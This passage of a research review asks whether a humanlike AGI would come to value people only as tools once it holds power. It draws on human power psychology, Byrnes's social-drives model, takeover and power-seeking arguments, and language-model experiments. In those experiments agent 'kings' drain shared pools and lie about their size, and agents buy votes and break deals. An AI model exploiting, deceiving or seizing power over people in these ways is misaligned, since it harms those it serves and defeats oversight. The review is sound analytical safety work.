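Nearly all the research on human power bears on the second premise. Studies by Van Kleef, Kipnis and Bendahan link power to weaker sympathy, less interest in subordinates' company and more selfish choices, and Gruenfeld's experiments support the more specific idea that power draws people towards those who are useful to them. The experiments on dependence and the studies of term limits give some reason to think the fourth premise matters. But none of these studies followed people who already cared about someone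 and then stopped needing them, the case most like the AGI's situation.

The argument does not require power to make anyone worse at perspective-taking. An AGI could predict exactly how a person would feel about losing his home without caring about it. So the failed replication of the sarcastic e-mail task does little to weaken the argument, and the studies of squeezing hands add little support.

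Experiments on people can't test the other premises. The first depends on what engineers build. On the third, Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* describes the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI gains advantages so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people can react. The fourth depends on whether machines could eventually do everything the AGI needs, including making its chips and repairing its power stations. If they did, then by Emerson's rule people would have no power over it.

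The last two steps are in some tension, because an AGI that needs nothing from people has little use for them as tools. An AGI that valued people only for their usefulness might treat them as tools while it still needed them to build its factories. The danger to them would be greatest afterwards, when it might ignore them or push them out of the way.

### A learning system steered by rewards

Byrnes has tried to work out what human social drives are in enough detail that an engineer could decide whether to copy them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that our genes specify. These circuits supply the innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

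The arrangement resembles reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system learns to repeat actions that bring it a numerical reward. Anyone building a brain-like AGI would have to decide what it found rewarding.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a single circuit underlies much of human compassion, spite, status-seeking and norm-following. It produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether we see someone as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about us.

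| | The other person is not thinking about us | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: we want them to be happy | Approval Reward: we want them to like and admire us |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: we want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: we want to pick a fight |

The strength of these rewards also depends on physiological arousal, the body's heightened alertness when we deal with someone who matters to us. This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says that as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would sort people into friends and enemies.

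He also distinguishes innate drives from desires, which are things a person has learned to want because they led to reward, such as world peace or a nap. Desires last only while they keep predicting reward. If you try something you used to enjoy and it is miserable and embarrassing, you might try it once more, but probably not ten times. A humanlike AGI could similarly stop wanting to help people if helping stopped leading to reward, even if nobody altered its drives.

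### How sympathy might fade

Byrnes lists five ways people fail to feel sympathy. We may not be thinking about the other person, may not see them as a person, may see them as an enemy, may see them as unimportant, or may wrongly believe that they are fine. His list is about humans, so applying it to an AGI is an inference, as is linking it to experiments on power.

Importance has the clearest connection with power. Byrnes thinks that arousal multiplies sympathy, and that it tracks how much seems to be at stake for us in dealing with someone. He gives no formula, but a simple one would be

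sympathy = friendliness × importance × how the other person feels.

Suppose a clerk's misery counts as -10, and his supervisor rates him 1 for both friendliness and importance. She feels -10, and helping him would count as only -3 for her, so she helps. If his importance to her falls to 0.2, she feels -2 and doesn't help. She likes him as much as before and knows how miserable he is, but his misery now bothers her less than helping him would.

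Unlike a supervisor who depends on a clerk, an AGI that depended on nobody might have very little at stake in dealing with any particular person, so it could feel little sympathy without disliking anyone. But powerlessness alone doesn't rule out sympathy, since people can sympathize even with something that has no power. Byrnes mentions, for example, people who worry about the suffering of teddy bears.

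Power could open the other routes too. An AGI that ran a country's food supply might work with totals and rarely think about individual people. Byrnes says that reading about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from what triggers our social feelings, and seeing a famine as figures in a spreadsheet might be similarly removed. An AGI that could predict people very accurately might also come to see them as mechanisms. And if people depended on it for their homes and food, they would have good reason to look contented when it checked on them, even if they weren't.

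The AGI could come to see people who resisted it as enemies. In his replies to readers of *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines that Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, which pushes Beth towards "enemy" in Alice's mind. People who tried to shut an AGI down would pose a more serious threat to it than Beth does to Alice.

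Sympathy can also weaken itself. Seeing a friend suffer hurts, which gives us a reason to help but also a reason to look away, or to decide that the friend is fine or doesn't deserve help. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. Power would probably make looking away easier. A supervisor who is upset by a clerk's unhappiness can move the clerk to another floor, but the clerk has no such power over the supervisor. An AGI might be able to avoid hearing complaints altogether.

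Byrnes claims that people unlearn desires that no longer predict reward. If sympathy stopped producing much reward, the desire to help would therefore start to fade. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the desire has a strength of 10, but helping now brings a reward of only 1, and each experience of helping closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the two. After twenty experiences, the desire would be down to about 2.1.

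### How the wish for approval might stop protecting people

According to *Social drives 2*, Approval Reward makes us want credit, admiration and a reputation for following the norms of people we like or look up to. Imagining how we look to others gives us a small reward, even without an audience. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day.

So approval can restrain people even when nobody will find out what they have done. Someone who breaks a norm in secret may feel uneasy, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside will feel anxious even if she knows it can't escape. Byrnes thinks this effect is real, at least in the short term, but possibly very small.

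Byrnes says his work on AGI makes him especially interested in whether approval still works under "extreme power imbalances". He draws this link between power and AGI himself, without citing the experiments on power. He says powerful people surround themselves with flunkies because they can choose their company, and it is nicer to spend time with people who admire them. The people around them also want their approval, so even frank people can turn into flatterers. Byrnes has felt this pull himself on the few occasions when he has talked to famous people he admires.

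An AGI could even build its own admirers. It might then want approval as much as ever, but that desire would no longer give it a reason to treat humans well. People with status have a reason to pay attention to others because they risk losing their respect, and an AGI that could create admirers would not face that risk.

The AGI might also stop caring what humans think. Byrnes says that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, whom they find embarrassing. An AGI far more capable than people might take its norms from other AGIs, and those norms might or might not include kindness to humans.

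An AGI that kept sympathy but lost the wish for approval would cause a different problem, because it might make people comfortable while ignoring what they wanted. Sympathy alone gives us some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes, and Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops us. Such an AGI would be denying people's autonomy, in Nussbaum's terms, rather than treating them as tools.

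### Byrnes's doubts about copying human drives

Byrnes does not recommend giving an AGI human social drives. *Social drives 2* leaves open whether engineers should install anything like this circuit. In a comment on his later post *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he says he did not mean to suggest that an AGI with Approval Reward is "definitely a great plan".

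One of his ideas is to fix the circuit so that the AGI sees everyone as a friend, which would remove spite. He thinks sympathy for victims would be enough to make such an AGI stand up to bullies. But he suspects that we understand other people's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so an AGI without spite might misread spiteful people. He thinks, with some regret, that an AGI may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. Even if the fix worked, the AGI could still see people as *unimportant* friends.

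If his account of sociopaths is right, engineers who copied most human drives but set arousal too low might also build an AGI that wanted to dominate people and had little concern for them from the start. He thinks sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which weakens both sympathy and the wish for approval but leaves most other drives, such as hunger, at normal strength. In a note added in May 2026, he connects this with the weak sense of self that some sociopaths seem to have. He thinks the desire to dominate others comes mainly from a separate drive to feel feared, which may be strong in some sociopaths.

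### Revolutionaries who mean well

The general worry is much older than Byrnes's posts. In *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation. Men who used power to take many wives and give their own children more food left more descendants. But a man who announced these plans would never become chief, and people are not perfect liars. So evolution could favour men who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt and that the tribe needed them, and who enjoyed power once they had it.

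Yudkowsky's young revolutionary has no secret plan to abuse power, but he doesn't know how he will react to having it. Yudkowsky says he once noticed the reaction in himself. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he drafted his own account and realized that he could make the reporter look bad without anyone challenging him. The thought gave him a surge of pleasure that lasted a few minutes. He did not publish the piece, and he thinks people can resist the temptation if they recognize it.

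Yudkowsky acknowledges a weakness in this explanation. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to stop any man from rising far above the others. If few of our ancestors ever had much power, evolution had fewer chances to shape what people do with it.

He was writing about humans, and he quoted Lord Acton rather than citing experiments. Extending his claim to a humanlike AGI is an inference. The AGI would behave the same way only if engineers copied the human response to power, perhaps without knowing it was there. The mechanism also differs from fading sympathy, because the revolutionary may care about his tribe as much as ever but has found something else he wants.

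### Values in unfamiliar conditions

In 2018 Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argued that human values probably fail in unfamiliar situations, just as machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. He suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations. Even a helpful AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up, and their values might then give "essentially random answers".

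One of Dai's examples resembles the situation of an AGI that rules over people it doesn't need. In it, you discover that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May you shut it down? Does it matter whether you save the game first, if you never intend to restart it? What if an identical copy is running on the same computer? Our instincts developed without any experience of such questions, so Dai doesn't trust them to answer correctly.

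Another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Dai agreed that this sometimes helps, but pointed out that people can also reason their way to terrible conclusions, and that an extremely persuasive argument can still be wrong.

Dai's worry is about humans whom AI makes powerful. Extending it to a humanlike AGI is a fairly small inference, since the AGI would be using humanlike values in conditions that no human has faced. But the worry is that these values would give random answers, which need not be selfish. The power research is supposed to show that concern for others falls as power rises, whereas on Dai's view a powerful AGI might just as easily become excessively devoted to people or their pets.

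### Uploaded people

An upload is a hypothetical copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. It would have human drives, so the first premise would be true of it. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected studies of powerful people for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI, partly because the studies might help predict how powerful uploads would behave.

Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explicitly made the connection to AGI in 2015. They considered uploading a team of researchers and running them much faster than everyone else, which would give them more time to work on safety. But the team might also have tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that humans have a long record of abusing power, though they thought engineers might be able to design humanlike AGIs that wouldn't abuse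 it.

They also used research on power to answer people who expect intelligent machines to cooperate with humans because cooperation benefits the machines. They replied that cooperation is beneficial between equals, but that an AGI that became much more powerful than people might do better by exploiting them. They proposed testing this idea in humans, who should tend to exploit the weak when they can if doing so was useful in evolution. They thought humans do show this tendency, since people who feel powerful devalue those with less power, see them as objects to manipulate and feel less compassion for their suffering.

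People who hold this view make the link between power research and AGI themselves. But Sotala and Yampolskiy use the findings to argue that exploitation can benefit the exploiter, which would be a problem with any AGI, humanlike or not. The evidence is also fairly weak, since the findings they describe resemble those of Kipnis's small experiment and Van Kleef and colleagues' correlational study.

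The economist Robin Hanson described how uploads' values could change without power corrupting anybody. Employers would make many copies of the uploads who worked well and agreed to copying. After enough rounds, most uploads might not mind being deleted as long as another copy of them survived. This raises the question of how much they would mind deleting somebody else, though Hanson's prediction is about how they would see their own deletion.

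### What human psychology adds

A more general argument doesn't depend on human psychology. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea that highly capable agents with the wrong objectives would have reasons to seek power over humans, because power helps with many goals. For example, a system that wanted only to prove theorems would benefit from more computers, so it might trick people into building them and stop anyone from switching them off. Such a system would treat people as tools or obstacles from the beginning, and would never have felt sympathy for them.

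A related argument is that AI systems will have goals that are alien to us. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later essay by Carlsmith, attributes a version of it to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On this view, current training methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training, and a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something humans would find worthless. Carlsmith isn't sure that current methods produce such drives, partly because the early training of current AI systems focuses on a vast amount of human material.

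If training on human material makes AI motives more like ours, alien goals become less worrying, but the argument from power may become more worrying. However, current training may not give a system human social drives, and the argument's first premise would then still be false.

A humanlike AGI might also begin with real concern for people and then lose it. An agent that planned carefully for its goals would have a reason to protect them, since it would achieve less of what it currently wants if its goals changed. So if engineers somehow gave such an agent the goal of caring about people, it would try to keep that goal. But Byrnes points out that humans are often quite happy for their goals to change as they grow older. A humanlike AGI might feel the same way, and give up its concern for people as easily as a teenager gives up a childhood hobby.

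This would make the problem hard to detect before the system gained power. If it were only pretending to care about people, it might slip up, or researchers might find its real goals by looking inside it. Neither would happen if it really did care at that stage, because there would be no pretence or hidden goal to find. Asking the system wouldn't help much either, since it might be as unaware as Yudkowsky's revolutionary of how power would change it.

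## The view that the human findings do not carry over to an AGI

Anyone who argues that a humanlike AGI would come to value people only for their usefulness has to assume that power would change the AGI roughly as it seems to change humans. That assumption could be wrong because an AGI would differ from a human boss in some important way, or because power doesn't change human bosses much. Some direct evidence also comes from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Researchers have put them in charge of other models, and occasionally of people.

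### An AGI would have attention to spare

Fiske argues that powerful people neglect their subordinates partly because there are too many of them to keep track of. An AGI might not have this problem, since it could run thousands of copies of itself at once. An AGI running a warehouse with fifteen thousand clerks could remember which of them had a sick child, a detail that a human supervisor may forget even with fifteen clerks. If the AGI knew each person well, it would have little use for stereotypes.

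This objection is right about harm that comes from ignorance. For example, an AGI would be unlikely to take a clerk off weekend shifts as a kindness without realizing that he needed the overtime.

But research on psychopathy shows that people can understand others' feelings without caring about them. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched videos of hands touching each other lovingly or painfully. When the offenders simply watched, their brains responded less than other people's. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference went away. The offenders seemed able to empathize but not inclined to do it unprompted.

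Understanding other people can make us treat them worse. In 2006 Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman asked people in competitive situations to consider how things looked to the others involved. Participants then judged that a smaller share was fair for themselves, but they took more, apparently because they expected the others to be selfish. An AGI that could predict everyone would also know who was too frightened to refuse it. Spare attention would therefore protect people from an AGI's mistakes, but it would not protect them if the AGI did not care about them.

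### Engineers could leave out the response to rank

If a particular feature of the brain makes human kindness weaken with power, engineers could try to copy the kindness without that feature. Yudkowsky thinks humans evolved to enjoy power because it helped them leave descendants. An AGI has no need to leave descendants, so it would lose nothing if the feature were left out.

One difficulty is that nobody has found such a feature, and it may not be separate from the things engineers want to keep. In Byrnes's account, our sympathy for someone depends on how much seems to be at stake for us in dealing with them. That doesn't sound like a response to rank that engineers could remove on its own.

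Another difficulty is that ordinary learning might produce the same behaviour without any such part. Suppose an AGI is planning a power line and can first ask a town's residents what they think, which takes 2 units of effort. There is a 10 percent chance that they would hate the plan, in which case they could delay it and add 100 units of effort. Asking saves 10 units on average, more than the 2 it takes, so the AGI learns to ask. Later it becomes so powerful that the residents can't delay anything. Asking still takes 2 units but no longer saves any, so the AGI learns to stop. It now ignores people who can't get in its way, even though nothing in it represents rank.

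The result changes if the AGI cares about the residents' unhappiness in itself. Suppose that building a line they hate would count as a loss of 50. Asking would then save 5 units on average, however weak the residents were, and the AGI would keep asking. The objection is therefore more promising if it supposes that engineers give the AGI a concern for people that doesn't depend on what people can do to it. The hard questions are whether engineers could do this and whether the concern would last.

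### Parents and infants

Parents have almost complete power over a newborn baby. The baby can't earn money, protect them or leave, and he disrupts their sleep. Most parents look after him anyway. So people can care a great deal about someone far weaker than they are and of no practical use to them.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, wants to build on this. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that at a conference in August 2025 he proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct". He argued, in remarks that Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes from CNN, that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. If so, people won't be able to keep a superintelligent AI submissive, so they need it to want to protect them. According to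 Fortune (2025), the only case Hinton could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

Hinton also answers the worry that such an AI would later drop its concern for people. He thinks most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is a good point about any agent that protects its current goals. But "most" may not be enough if a single exception could do enormous damage. A humanlike AGI might also be as relaxed about changes in its goals as Byrnes thinks people are.

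The proposal had a mixed reception. Futurism called it strange. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that she disagreed with Hinton's framing and wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. The AI researcher Yann LeCun was more sympathetic. He thought engineers should build in objectives such as empathy and submission to humans, which would work like instincts. Hinton said he didn't know how to do it technically. He repeated the idea at a summit in New York in 2026, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* ("Is AI a new entity or a prediction tool?", 2026) reports that it set off a dispute among cognitive scientists.

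The main problem with the comparison is that parental care is narrow. Parents who fed their own children left more descendants than parents who fed everybody's, so evolution favoured a strong concern for a few people. Many slave-owners who adored their own children sold the children of slaves. An AGI with an exact copy of human parental instincts might adore the systems it had built and treat humans much as those owners treated the children they sold.

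Still, parental care can extend beyond kin, since people adopt children and dote on dogs. A reed warbler will even feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own young out of the nest. Parents respond to cues, not directly to genes, so engineers might be able to give an AGI cues that pick out humans. But the AGI might then find or build something that fits those cues better than humans do, much as a cuckoo chick begs so insistently that it sounds like a whole brood.

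Li's worry about agency would remain even if the instinct worked perfectly. Good parents decide what a baby eats and when he goes to bed. An adult treated this way could be safe and loved and still have no say in his own life.

### Small effects and short experiments

A sceptic could also argue that there is no human effect to carry over to an AGI, because power had almost no effect on perspective-taking when researchers repeated the sarcastic e-mail task with nearly 3,000 people.

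The reply is that those people had spent a few minutes remembering power, whereas an AGI might spend decades controlling what everyone needs. Even if remembering power had no bad effect on them, we learn very little from that about the effects of holding so much power for so long.

That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that lasting power does harm. We know whisky impairs drivers because researchers have studied drunk drivers, but no comparable body of research exists on people who gained enormous power and stopped needing anybody. So the sceptic is right that experiments in which people recall having power give little reason to expect an AGI to change. The argument has to rest on other evidence, such as Bendahan's experiments with real control over money.

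### Language models as guards, bosses and kings

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment on AI systems with power over others. It was inspired by the Stanford Prison Experiment, a controversial 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. One language model played a guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. The researchers made some guards abusive and some respectful, and gave others no personality.

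They generated 2,000 conversations with five models, but two of the models usually failed at the task, for example by swapping roles halfway through. The analysis of abuse therefore covers 993 conversations from the other three. A program scored each message for toxic language. Compared with guards who had no set personality, abusive guards raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by about 25 percentage points, and respectful guards lowered it by about 12. The guard was more toxic than the prisoner in nearly every set-up.

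Abuse also appeared when neither agent had a set personality, and Campedelli and colleagues conclude that the roles alone were enough to produce it. But every guard also had the goal of maintaining order and control, and the experiment included no conversations between equals for comparison. The models may also have learned from fiction how prison guards talk. They were small models that have long since been surpassed, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

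Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave language models a kind of power that is easier to measure. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can normally take up to $30 a round. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. Each agent's payoff for the round is

(amount it takes) ÷ 3 + (amount left in the pool) ÷ 4.

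In the equal version, all four choose at the same time. In the others, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the rest took. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool beforehand and can lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds in five runs for each of the six models that Borah describes in most detail.

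| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted |
|---|---|
| All equal | 27 of 30 |
| One boss | 14 of 30 |
| One king | 7 of 30 |
| One king who can lie | 4 of 30 |

The trend is clear, but the evidence is weaker than 30 runs would suggest. Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so repeated runs of one model were often nearly identical.

A king who takes $60 gains $20 and loses $15 from his share of the pool, so he ends the round $5 ahead while each of the other three loses $15. But a smaller pool grows back less, so a selfish king who planned ahead would leave enough for the pool to recover each time and empty it in the last round.

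Most of the kings did not play this way. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took nearly everything in the first round and the game ended. The whole group earned about 42 on average, so even a king who kept all of it would have earned far less than the 258 or so that each individual earned in the equal version. The same model answered every question correctly on a separate test of how much it could safely take. This looks more like bad play than skilful exploitation, so we can't infer much from it about an AGI, which would presumably play well.

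GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, played better. In the runs where their pools survived, the kings took little until the final round and then took a large share. We would expect this from someone who cooperates only while there is something to gain. However, GPT-4o's peasants also waited until the last round to take more than their fair share, so power may explain little of the behaviour.

Borah also compared the models with 19 human kings from the 2011 experiment that inspired the game. The humans took $18.16 on average. In the first round, the models' averages ranged from $12.60 for o3 to $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini. The human kings played only one round, so they had no future pool to protect, yet they still took less than the greediest models.

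Kings who could lie about the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less. Offering a model a way to lie may suggest that it is supposed to lie. But the greed doesn't seem to come from the word "king". When Borah called the agents "Agent A" and "Agent D", the two models tested behaved almost exactly as before. This gives some support to the idea that a system can exploit a position of power without any special response to rank.

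### Language models as managers

*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether an AI would treat people as tools. The researchers asked 800 people and 21 language models to act as managers and assign tasks to either a human worker or an AI. The managers knew how accurate each was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the task. From their choices, the researchers estimated an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment needed to make up for losing one point of accuracy. A higher rate means that the manager gives more weight to the result relative to the worker's experience.

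In the first study, which did not specify how important the tasks were, the human managers' rate was about 3.5 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy. In the second, it was 3.0 for low-stakes tasks, 4.0 for medium and 6.1 for high. Suppose a worker is 10 points less accurate than the AI but would enjoy the task by 40 points. If we ignore any general preference for humans or AIs, the average person would give the worker a low-stakes task, because 30 points of enjoyment would be enough to make up for the lower accuracy. A high-stakes task would require 61 points, so the average person would give it to the AI.

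The models reacted to the stakes much more strongly than people did. With low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave the worker's enjoyment more weight than people, but with high stakes, 19 gave it less. Eleven had a rate above 20, so even the smallest difference in accuracy (5 points) outweighed the greatest possible enjoyment (100 points).

So most of these models were more considerate than people when it required little sacrifice and less considerate when it required a lot. This doesn't show a loss of concern, since a good manager might also ignore enjoyment if the task were, say, checking the dose of a drug. Collins and colleagues also made everyone a manager, so their results can't show whether power changed anyone's priorities. But the pattern is a reason not to rely on an AI's behaviour in small matters to judge how it would treat people.

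*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five agents decided how much to put into a shared fund, and one of them, the manager, could fine or reward the others. In some versions, the agents elected the manager every five rounds. Claude and Qwen were the only models that offered private deals for votes when the job had no salary. When it paid 5 tokens a round, three more models did so, though at lower rates. Claude's rate rose only slightly, from 20.0 to 23.8 offers per 100 turns, and GPT-4o never made any offers. The agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace.

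Buying votes and then breaking the promise is a clear case of using others as a means. But Seyedin and colleagues told every agent to "maximize your own total earnings", so the agents were partly following instructions. The researchers also ran each version only five times and give no margins of error, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

Other experiments test whether models given a higher-ranking role talk or act like powerful people. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher. Human leaders say "we" more and "I" less than the people they lead, and four of the models reproduced this. For GPT-4.1, "I" and similar words made up 1.7 percent of the higher-ranking speaker's words and 2.3 percent of the lower-ranking speaker's. Lower-status people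 also tend to adapt their style more to the other speaker, but the models showed no significant difference of this kind.

Higher-ranking speakers were also more persuasive, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, and their harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. These results concern how subordinates respond to power, so they don't show how the powerful treat subordinates.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested whether senior AI agents make proper use of what their subordinates give them. Eight models played judges, committee chairs and conference chairs choosing which papers to accept. As judges, they repeated a planted error in only 2.9 percent of rulings. As committee chairs, they cited a witness's claim without either of the witness's limits on it in 20 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model. As conference chairs, they sided with three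 vague reviews against one detailed review in 20 to 71 percent of decisions. Reminding the conference chairs of their duties cut the average from 48 to 28 percent.

These agents could open every document, so access to information about people doesn't guarantee that a system will use it. That slightly weakens the argument that an AGI would have attention to spare, although an AGI would be more capable than these models. No model read the same material in the role of an equal, so the failures may have nothing to do with rank.

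*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) uses the kind of comparison that would help. In one version, a manager can reject a worker's output and make it try again, and in the other, the same agent is a peer that can only comment. However, the experiment tests whether authority improves the team's work, not whether it changes how the manager regards others.

### Why language models are weak evidence about a humanlike AGI

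A language model learns from human writing, including many stories about cruel guards and greedy kings. Developers then train it further to behave as they want. So when a model playing a guard insults a prisoner, it may be continuing a familiar kind of story, and when a model playing a manager is considerate, the later training may be the reason. In a humanlike AGI, concern for others would come from built-in social drives instead. Power could therefore make either system less considerate without having that effect on the other.

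This means that the kings who emptied the pool are poor evidence that a humanlike AGI would exploit people, just as a kind AI manager would be poor evidence that it wouldn't. The experiments are more relevant if engineers build the first AGI from language models, but such a system might not have humanlike motives.

Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. People who write an essay about power in an experiment may likewise guess the hypothesis, but the problem may be worse with models, because they may have read about the original experiment. Campedelli and colleagues told the agents in half of their scenarios that they were in a study modelled on the Stanford Prison Experiment, and this made little difference to how toxic the agents were. But the other agents could easily have recognized the experiment from the roles of guard and prisoner.

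Seyedin and colleagues told some agents that the other players were real people recruited online. Five of the six models contributed to the fund in at least 96 percent of turns, whatever they were told about the other players. These models may treat humans and AIs alike, but they contributed so often that there was little room for a difference to show, and they may not have believed that the other players were human. It is also hard to predict how suspicion would affect a model's behavior, since the model might try to look fair to the examiners or play its part with more enthusiasm.

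Evidence from a real workplace avoids some of these problems. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna gave one worker warnings and extra training for months, and had to be reminded of its own rules before it recommended letting the worker go. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would have let the worker go much sooner.

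This might be patience, or Luna may just have lost track of its rules. Luna also needed its workers, because it couldn't do the shop's physical work itself. Its power over them was limited too. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and that people at the company reviewed the decision to fire one of them before carrying it out.
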